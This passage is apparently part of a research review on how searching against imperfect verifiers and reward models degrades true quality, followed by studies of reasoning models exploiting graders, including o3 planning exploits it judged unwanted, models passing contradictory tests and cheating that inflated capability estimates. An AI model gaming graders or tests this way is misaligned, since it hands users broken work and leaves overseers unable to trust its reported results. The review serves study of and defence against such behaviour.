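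The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The score then peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers, is still 1.16 with 60,000, and falls back to the level of an average answer at about 200 billion. The decline is slow because d grows slowly with N, from 1.9 at 100 answers to 3.2 at 60,000.

The earlier example, with an even split between quality and error, showed that independent, normally distributed errors would not have caused this fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had a different distribution or the errors were of another kind.

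More training data for the reward model raised true scores and reduced the decline. Using a larger model to generate the answers made less difference than the researchers expected. True scores peaked at almost the same d for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model didn't exploit the evaluator any sooner.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of training data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers. In the simplest version of their model, nothing distinguishes the remaining answers from average ones, so a search can do no better than to pick the best of those 2M. If true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, the gain over an average answer is at most

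σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M))

Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%.

They tested the rule by treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter judge as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on M of its comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest true score each reached with up to 8,192 answers per question. This peak score rose roughly in line with √(ln M), although ln M fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. The result covers the height of the peak, not the size of any fall beyond it. It implies that a developer who wants to search harder needs more comparisons. According to the paper's formulas, the largest useful number of answers per question grows at a rate between √M and M.

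### Programs that pass the tests and are wrong

Unit tests only accept or reject a program, so a search that uses them can stop at the first program that passes. Stroebl and colleagues measured how often that program is wrong.

The experiments used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. Each has an extended version, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests for the same tasks. The original tests served as the verifier, and a program was treated as correct if it passed the extended tests. A false pass was therefore a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval+ and 50 for MBPP+.

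Some of the programs that wrongly passed contained simple mistakes. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program that first converted decimals to whole numbers passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. Stroebl and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between a model's accuracy on a single try and the accuracy of its passing programs. These false passes limit how much a weak model can gain from resampling. If 85% of a weak model's passing programs are right, it can't match a strong model that is right 90% of the time on its first try, even with unlimited tries. Many of the models tested were in this position relative to GPT-4o, the strongest in the study.

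On measure (c), accuracy levelled off without falling. The ceilings in the study's graphs are all above 50%, so on measure (a) these models usually found a true solution before a false pass. But measure (b), the share of accepted programs that were false passes, rose with more tries. Most of the later passes came from hard tasks, as in the earlier example.

This matters if wrong programs do harm. The study scored a true solution as 1, gave a false pass a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and scored 0 if no program passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. In general, if the penalty is c, another try is worthwhile only if more than c/(1 + c) of the passes it adds are genuine, which is 80% for a penalty of 4 and 89% for a penalty of 8. If even the first try falls short of this, the best number of tries is zero, which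 also happened in the study.

The false share rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, so those models could make many more tries when false passes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no obvious explanation for the difference. Much of the overall effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. The models are also old. If the study's trend continues, today's much stronger models should produce fewer false passes on tasks this easy.

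False passes also tended to be worse written. For example, they broke the requested naming conventions more often than correct programs did. A developer might be able to look for such flaws as an easy extra check, though they could soon become less informative if a search selected for tidy code.

### What a verifier's ROC curve shows

Many verifiers give each answer a score, and the developer sets the threshold that the score must reach for the answer to pass. A higher threshold rejects more wrong answers, but also more correct ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve graphs this trade-off. Its horizontal axis is the share of wrong answers that pass, and its vertical axis is the share of correct answers that pass. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, which runs from the bottom left corner, where every answer is rejected, to the top right, where every answer passes.

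A verifier that scores at random produces a straight diagonal line between those corners, because it always accepts equal shares of correct and wrong answers. A perfect verifier's curve goes straight up the left side and then along the top. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it is 0.5 for the random verifier and 1 for the perfect one. In *UniScale* (2026), a verifier tested on 105,840 answers had an area of 0.81.

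Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that, on a single question, this curve and the model's accuracy on one try completely determine the accuracy of both resampling and best-of-N. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and an invented verifier has the following thresholds:

| Threshold | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Average number of tries | Accuracy of the first answer to pass |
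|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| Lenient | 95% | 60% | 1.5 | 28% |
| Medium | 70% | 20% | 3.3 | 47% |
| Strict | 20% | 2% | 18 | 71% |

If the ROC curve is straight between these points, its area is 0.80. Making the threshold even stricter then rejects more correct and wrong answers in the same proportion, so the accuracy stays at 71% however many tries the search makes. In general, with a single-try accuracy of π and a slope of s at the bottom left corner, accuracy approaches

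sπ/(sπ + 1 − π)

In the example, s is 10 because the strict threshold accepts correct answers at ten times the rate it accepts wrong ones.

Best-of-N approaches the same limit, but more slowly. With this verifier, it picks a correct answer 36% of the time when it draws three answers, 61% with 18 and 71% with 100. Resampling is more efficient because it stops as soon as it finds a good enough answer, whereas best-of-N always draws all N. Dorner and colleagues prove that resampling with the right threshold does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of tries, provided the curve gets no steeper from left to right.

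The same condition determines whether more search can reduce accuracy. The slope at any point on the curve shows how common a score is among correct answers relative to wrong ones. If the slope never increases from left to right, higher scores are always at least as trustworthy as lower ones, so the accuracy of best-of-N never falls as N grows, in line with Iyengar's result.

A small fault among the highest scores is enough to break this condition. Suppose the invented verifier gives a perfect score to one wrong answer in a hundred, and never to a correct one. The curve then starts with a short flat stretch along the bottom. The area under it hardly changes, but best-of-N accuracy peaks at about 53% with 20 answers, falls to 32% with 100 and is close to zero with 1,000. Resampling with the medium threshold would still be right about 45% of the time.

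The theorem applies to one question at a time, but average accuracy can fall only if accuracy falls on at least one question. So if the decline in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment wasn't chance, their verifier must have given its highest scores to wrong answers unusually often on some questions.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that results from small pools can't guarantee anything about large ones. The change in accuracy from one answer to two depends on the area under the whole curve, while the limit depends only on the slope in one corner. Almost any results up to a given pool size are compatible with both a verifier whose accuracy approaches 100% in larger pools and one whose accuracy falls to zero. The successful forecast by Gao and colleagues is consistent with this proof because it relied on a regularity found in one family of reward models. Another evaluator may not follow the same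 formula.

In experiments with small Qwen and Llama models, the theory predicted accuracy on single questions very closely. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost the same accuracy with pools of up to three answers, but their accuracies diverged with larger pools. On all of GSM8K, a verifier with 4 billion parameters at first did as well as one with 32 billion, then fell behind. Across whole sets of questions, best-of-N was less accurate than resampling with small pools but caught up as the pools grew. On measure (c), accuracy plateaued rather than declined. For resampling, this result also bears on measure (b), because the false share of accepted answers is 100% minus the accuracy.

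### Judging each step

A guided search can use a verifier while the model is still writing. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared guided search with plain repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and the harder MATH collection.

Their beam search wrote eight continuations of every partial solution it kept, and a verifier chose which would survive. They tried two kinds of verifier. An outcome verifier estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and a step verifier judges whether the latest step is correct. The study counted a problem as solved if any of the finished solutions was right. The table shows how far guided search was ahead of plain sampling, or behind it, on MATH with one of the two models, in percentage points:

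| Verifier and number of finished solutions | Easiest problems | Middle level | Hardest problems | Hardest problems, with none in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome verifier, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Step verifier, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Step verifier, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Guided search did better when it returned a single solution and much worse when it returned 32. It fell furthest behind on harder problems, where developers most want it to help. The comparison also favored guided search, which wrote eight candidate steps for every one it kept.

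The cause was mostly bad selection. The researchers completed partial solutions several times to see which could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures with the outcome verifier, the model had written one or more promising partial solutions at some step and the verifier had discarded them all. Solutions in a beam often share their early steps, so a single bad choice can ruin many of them, whereas plain samples are independent.

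These results count one correct solution among 32 as a success, regardless of how the verifier rated it, so they don't measure false passes among finished answers. They are closest to measure (c), but assume that a correct solution is always chosen when there is one. Keeping more partial solutions raised the success rate, but more slowly than plain sampling did. Generating more candidates for the same eight places left the success rate flat or lowered it.

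A little randomness made the search more likely to keep at least one promising candidate when the researchers chose partial solutions by lottery, with better odds for higher scores. At the middle setting, the improvement was 2% on GSM8K, 5.4% on MATH and 10% to 12% on levels missing from the training data. Finishing each partial solution once and scoring the result gave a smaller improvement, of 1.7% to 6%. These figures are for single selection steps, so they don't show how many more problems the whole search would solve. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proposes letting the search backtrack, because small errors in a step verifier can build up as the model writes.

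Dalal and colleagues tested how much the choice of evaluator matters by running the same beam search with two evaluators. They used 5,975 questions in ten subjects and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. One evaluator was perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. It needs no extra training, and the search favoured reasoning with low perplexity. The other was a step scorer trained on marked maths solutions. With a beam width of k, the search chose among k² candidates at each step, so a width of 4 meant 16 candidates.

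| Model | Change from width 1 to width 4 with perplexity | Accuracy with the step scorer, width 1 to width 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Almost none | 71.7% to 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 points | 59.2% to 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 points | 42.3% to 51.2% |

With perplexity, measure (c) fell for two models and did not change for the third. With the step scorer, all three models did best at the greatest width, although Mistral dipped at width 3. The declines with perplexity are uncertain. Llama fell 5.4 points between width 1 and width 4, where the standard errors were 1.3 and 3.4 points. If the two results are independent, the fall is only about one and a half times its own standard error, so chance could account for it.

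Dalal and colleagues stopped at width 4, where a single run on one subject already took about a week on a powerful graphics processor. Their gains from the step scorer don't conflict with the losses that Yu, Li and Wang found for a similar scorer, because guided search was also ahead in that experiment when it returned few solutions. Yu, Li and Wang compared guided search with an equal number of plain samples, whereas Dalal and colleagues compared it with a single answer.

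### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The most direct remedy is to improve the verifier. In the self-checking experiments described earlier, judging each answer many times raised accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) improved best-of-N on long tasks for AI agents by combining repeated judgements with a finer scoring scale and separate criteria.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, kept the same flawed reward model and tried to detect when not to trust it. Because reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar answers, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to ordinary answers. On an unusual answer, the small network's predictions are worse, and the method subtracts a penalty based on the size of its error:

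adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Reinforcement learning programs often use the same kind of prediction error as a bonus for exploring new situations, whereas this method uses it as a penalty.

They drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model. The small network learned only from answers to GSM8K training problems, so the other two tests were unfamiliar to it. BigBench-Hard isn't a maths test at all. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any pool size, followed by the accuracy with 512 answers:

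| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The first column shows a clear decline on measure (c) in all three tests, and accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two other reward models. The penalty reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Yu, Wu and Block describe accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with the penalty, but their figures show it falling 1.5 points from its peak.

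On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. Using the reward model lowered accuracy there, and a weaker penalty would have lowered it further. The right penalty strength therefore depends on how bad the reward model is. On GSM8K, accuracy with 512 answers in this experiment was 71.2% with no penalty, 76.0% with a moderate penalty and 81.0% with a strong one. To choose between these settings, a developer needs some questions with known answers.

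Part of the improvement may come from detecting formatting errors, which is simpler than detecting bad reasoning. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That solution also left out the required format for the final answer, which ordinary solutions usually include, so a rule that rejected badly formatted answers would have caught it too.

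The penalty can also remove correct answers on questions where the usual answer is wrong. In the competition problem described earlier, only one of the 200 answers was correct. If that answer had used an unusual argument, a strong penalty could have removed it.

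## Does a reasoning model that thinks longer exploit its grader more?

In the last section's experiments, a program used an evaluator's scores to decide which answers to keep. A reasoning model that thinks for longer usually decides which ideas to keep without access to a score, so the formulas for the largest of many errors don't directly apply.

The model can still exploit a flaw by guessing how the grader works from the wording of the task, reading the grader's code if it has access, or repeating a habit from training. Access to the code seems to matter a lot. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a 2025 post by the AI testing organisation METR, reported that OpenAI's o3 exploited the grader in 0.7% of runs on one collection of software tasks. On a second collection, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or at least 30%. One likely reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring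 function there, although METR notes that the tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different.

Unlike an evolved robot controller, a reasoning model can also recognise when a strategy is a shortcut. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its exploits fitted what the user wanted, and it answered "no" every time, though it had still planned the exploit.

Most of the search against a grader happens in training, before a user picks "high effort". As METR points out, a model gets no reward for its score in an evaluation, so if it exploits the grader there, it probably learned to do so when exploits earned reward. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained models on tasks with a deliberate loophole and varied how hard the loophole was to use. With the easiest version, reward came close to its maximum after a few training steps. Harder versions took longer but reached nearly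 the same reward.

Agents that can run the grader as they work are an exception. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents had four hours to improve a learning algorithm. Between the lowest and highest effort settings, the median number of scored attempts rose from 4 to 16, and output grew from 11,000 to 109,000 tokens. For these agents, higher effort partly means ordinary guided search with more calls to the evaluator.

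### Two predictions

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes two ways longer reasoning could affect exploitation. If exploits require planning, a model with more time to think should find more of them. If they are closer to a first impulse, and the model's reasoning is mostly well-behaved, more time gives it a chance to decide against them.

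More thinking should also help a model solve tasks properly, leaving fewer unsolved tasks on which it might exploit the grader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model at low effort solves 40 of 100 tasks properly and exploits the grader on 20% of the other 60, which makes 12 exploits. At high effort it solves 70 properly and exploits the grader on 30% of the other 30, which makes 9. The exploit rate on tasks it can't solve has risen, but the total number of exploits has fallen, and the false share of its passes (measure (b)) has dropped from 23% to 11%.

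If all 100 tasks were impossible, the same model would produce 20 exploits at low effort and 30 at high effort. Many experiments use impossible tasks because any pass must then be an exploit. These experiments measure what a model does when it can't solve a task, but not how much less often that happens when it thinks longer.

### Eight settings with a tempting shortcut

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a sales agent can't reach its quota with valid sales. In another, a model has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing. Two use programming problems, easy in one and hard in the other, with one incorrect test. The others involve customer service, sorting email and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Every frontier model they tested exploited most of the settings at least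 some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least.

To measure the effect of training, they compared four pairs of models with published weights. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model had the higher exploit rate in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase came from the OLMo pair, whose first model had already learned from reasoning written by two models trained with reinforcement learning. The next smallest was 56%.

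The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Developers use a lot of maths and programming problems in this kind of training, so the models may have learned to exploit tests there. But some of the increase probably comes from greater ability, because the first models sometimes made too little progress on the complicated tasks to exploit anything. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't see the developers' training records for the frontier models, so they couldn't tell whether that training had rewarded exploits or only a style of reasoning that leads to them.

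They then varied the reasoning effort of six models. For the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant a budget of 2,480 tokens and high effort meant 16,000. For OpenAI's models and Gemini 3 Pro, they used the developers' "low" and "high" settings.

All six models had a higher average exploit rate at high effort. The error bars overlapped for three of them, but if effort made no difference, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time. The effect was largest for OpenAI's models. However, every model had at least one setting in which more effort lowered the exploit rate. In the sales setting, for example, the Claude models exploited less with more effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exploited more.

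With no reasoning, the Claude models exploited the grader at least as often as they did at high effort. A little thinking therefore seems to reduce exploitation, and more thinking seems to undo some or all of that reduction. This fits both predictions, since a model could first correct an impulse to exploit the grader and then find reasons to go ahead, but three levels of effort are too few to tell.

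The experiment tests only part of the second prediction. In the sales, summary and programming settings, no honest answer can get full marks, so thinking longer can lead the model to give an honest answer that scores lower, but not to find a real solution that scores as well as the exploit.

### Effort and solutions

A token budget also only limits how much a model can think. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a budget of either 4,000 or 32,000 thinking tokens per request. For its first programs, the model used a median of 18,600 tokens per session with the small budget and 17,800 with the large one. It thought in short bursts of about 400 tokens, so it rarely came near either limit. Comparing exploit rates between those sessions would not have tested the effect of longer thinking. A weak effect of "effort" can therefore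 mean that the model hardly changed how much it thought.

Several studies from late 2026 vary effort on fixed tasks and count solutions, but not exploits. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) does this for eight models and also measures cost. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, going from low to high effort improved five of ten models, made no clear difference to four and harmed one, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its score fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it got caught in repetitive reasoning and ran out of steps, so true quality, measure (c), declined without an exploit.

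*GameASG-Bench* (2026) gave one model the same 47 game-programming tasks at three levels of effort. The model fully succeeded on 7 tasks at low effort, 19 at high and 18 at maximum. Its programs passed the largest share of individual checks at maximum effort, even though full successes had stopped rising. A search that had begun to fit the checks instead of the task would produce this pattern. But a difference of one task in 47 is well within chance, and passing more checks is real progress even if the game still fails others.

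An experiment on repeated attempts in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) comes closer to addressing the question. The researchers took tasks from two programming collections and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, so any program that passed had exploited the tests. They kept reasoning effort at medium but compared a single submission with several, giving the model feedback on the failed tests after each one.

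On average, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on the original SWE-Bench tasks from 80% to 83%. On one set of impossible versions of these tasks, it raised the exploit rate from 33% to 38%. So extra search with feedback increased both, and exploits slightly more. But the extra submissions wouldn't necessarily produce more exploits than solutions in ordinary use, because most of the original tasks ended in a pass anyway, and a model that has solved a task has no reason to exploit its tests.

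### Why a longer task isn't a longer search

A dose-response test of search varies the amount of search while keeping the task fixed. Comparing long tasks with short ones changes the task too, so it doesn't isolate the effect of more search. People often treat evidence about long tasks as evidence about more search because agents write more and take more steps on them.

An agent that takes more steps has more chances to exploit its grader, so its exploit rate per task rises even if it searches no harder at any step. If it has a 1% chance of exploiting the grader at each step, it will do so at least once in 4.9% of five-step tasks and 6.8% of seven-step tasks.

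*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on chains of up to seven steps, such as cleaning data, training a small model on it and evaluating the result. Every task had an honest solution, and the shortcuts were ones that ordinary testing set-ups leave open. The exploit rate was low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four steps, jumped at five and then levelled off or fell slightly.

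Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step, the first that the grader checks against hidden data. Until then, an agent can check its own work. If so, the jump comes from what the agent can verify, not from the chain's length. The sample is also small. Each model ran only five chains of each length, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five amounts to about five chains out of 65.

Thaman also made each task harder without changing the available shortcuts, by adding data, decoys and tighter limits. Successful honest runs then took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, of which the table shows seven:

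| Model | Exploit rate on standard tasks | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude 4.5 models could be due to chance, but the pattern across all 13 models is very unlikely to be. It suggests that models exploit a grader more when the honest route gets longer relative to the shortcut.

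Zhong and colleagues found the opposite. The easier a SWE-Bench task was in its original form, the more often models exploited its impossible version. The two results may be compatible, because Thaman made only the honest work harder, whereas exploiting a complicated SWE-Bench task can also require understanding the code. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on 20 tasks and found that more of the models tended to attempt exploits on harder tasks.

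Repeated failure may be part of the reason. *Breaking Bad* (2026) used 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks, none involving cheating, to find a pattern in a model's internal activity that tracks whether a task is going badly. In a Qwen model, runs that ended in an exploit began to differ from honest failures on this measure about five turns before the exploit. Slightly weakening the pattern cut the exploit rate from 97% to 39%. Weakening it further stopped the exploits, but only because the model no longer detected that it was failing. Longer thinking could raise or lower the exploit rate, since it gives a model more chances to fail but also more chances to solve the task.

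Zhao and colleagues measured task length and search separately. The gap between pass rates on the visible and hidden tests was bigger for larger programs. In the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

On the same tasks, the gap never disappeared during the search, and for two of the three agents it clearly grew late in the search. The worst gaps often grew too. A growing gap alone doesn't show that extra search did harm, but it did in one run on a task to build a compiler. An early candidate passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, and the search later replaced it with a candidate that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

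Most of the gap came from programs whose features worked individually but failed in combination. Deliberate exploits were rare. Test scores also guided this search, so it is closer to the cyclist making small edits to her best route than to a model thinking for longer.

### Which kind of training, and how open the grader is

Thaman's clearest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a base model. DeepSeek refined V3 mainly with example answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. On the standard tasks, V3 exploited the grader 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, about 23 times as often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared V3 with R1, another DeepSeek reasoning model, and found that R1's rate was 56% higher. Both studies found an increase, but its size is very uncertain because they used different tasks and different reasoning models.

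Thaman also found higher exploit rates in the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning. These comparisons are weaker because the models differ in many other ways. The two Claude 4.5 models also had reinforcement learning as part of a broader training programme, and neither exploited anything on the standard tasks. So reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce a model that exploits graders.

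Changing the environment also had a large effect. Thaman hardened it by limiting which files the agent could read, protecting the grader, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. Across all models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. In the terms used earlier, hardening reduced q, the chance of a false pass, and left p almost unchanged. The hardening covers only the exploits that today's models attempt, and Thaman expects more capable models to find subtler ones.

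Protecting a grader doesn't stop models from trying to exploit it. *OWE-Bench* (2026) ran 14 models on long engineering tasks and found exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, but eight attempts of other kinds earned some credit. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and in 57.1% of their verdicts, its judges concluded that the submitted solution exploited one. Exploit rates from different benchmarks mostly reflect how many shortcuts the designers left open, so comparing them can't show whether models are getting better or worse.

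When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, exploits fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored performance on those tasks but blocked only some of the exploits. Zhao and colleagues found that richer tests had mixed effects. Adding tests that combine features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but the gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task, apparently because the agent couldn't satisfy so many requirements at once.

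How a task is set up can affect exploitation more than reasoning effort did in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' experiment. On one set of impossible tasks, GPT-5's exploit rate was 92% with loose instructions and 1% when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and report faulty tests. Letting it hand the problem back to a person lowered its rate on another set from 54% to 9%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. However, in METR's 2025 tests, asking o3 not to cheat had almost no effect, and it exploited one task in at least 14 of 20 runs under every wording.

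### Do abler models exploit more?

Comparisons of strong and weak models give conflicting results on whether stronger models exploit their graders more. If longer thinking makes a model more capable, these comparisons might indicate its effect, although they don't test it directly by varying how long a model thinks.

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally exploited the impossible tasks more. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, exploited 76% of one set. But the newer, more capable Claude models had lower rates than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the most capable models in Thaman's study, ability and exploit rate hardly seem connected. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5%, and no exploits on the standard tasks, while o3 succeeded almost as often and had an exploit rate of 11.8%.

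Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores for more capable models. Nearly all their models passed the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. Most of the gap came from features that didn't work together, so the result mainly shows that more capable models write better programs. It gives little evidence of how often they would exploit a test on purpose.

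In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made it hard to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures reliable. A graph of exploits against ability can therefore mislead, because undetected exploits make a model look more capable.

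Other recent models don't follow the same trend. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five models coding tasks with a contradictory test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the bad test in 238 of them. The other three, including a version of GPT-5.6, cheated in 264 of 360. Such a wide gap between current models probably comes from how their developers trained them.

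In a September 2026 review, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) also calls the evidence mixed on how often more capable models exploit their graders, but finds that their exploits are becoming more sophisticated. Studies can reach different verdicts on the same model depending on what they count as an exploit. *Coding or Cheating?* treats earlier reports of exploits by Claude models as resolved, based on tests with Claude Opus 4.8. But Rogero cites an audit in which Cursor, a coding software company, judged that 63% of the same model's successful solutions to another set of tasks came from looking up a known answer.

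*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies shortcuts in science and maths problems, where the model sees no tests or scoring code. It counts an answer as a shortcut if the model reached it by guessing, trial and error or an unproved formula when the problem called for a derivation. Such an answer may still be right, so it is a false pass only if the goal is sound reasoning.

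Shortcuts made up 2.2% of solutions on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Weaker models took more shortcuts. Among answers marked correct, the share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. But when a stronger model took a shortcut, it was more likely to reach the right answer, so an answer key would catch fewer of its shortcuts.

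Successive versions of GPT and Gemini took fewer shortcuts. Claude Opus's shortcut rate also fell, from 50% to 20% over three versions, but then rose to 35% with version 4.8. These comparisons are across models and problems, so they don't show how reasoning length affects a single model. Longer reasoning could raise the rate by allowing more trial and error, or lower it by leaving room for a proper derivation.

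A panel of language models judged the solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore describe all their rates as lower bounds, but this doesn't quite follow, because with those error rates false alarms would outnumber missed shortcuts whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions were really shortcuts. The panel must have a lower false-alarm rate on easy problems, since it flagged only 2.2% of solutions there, but the figures for the stronger models could be too high.

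Ren and colleagues also told three strong models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up. On hard problems, the strictest instructions reduced shortcuts from 22.3% of solutions to 6.9%, and the share of problems with a correct answer from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share with a correct answer and sound reasoning fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. So the models had mostly used shortcuts where they couldn't find a real solution. On competition maths, one version of the instructions raised the share of sound, correct solutions from 51.9% to 56.2%, which suggests that the models had sometimes taken shortcuts on problems they could solve properly.
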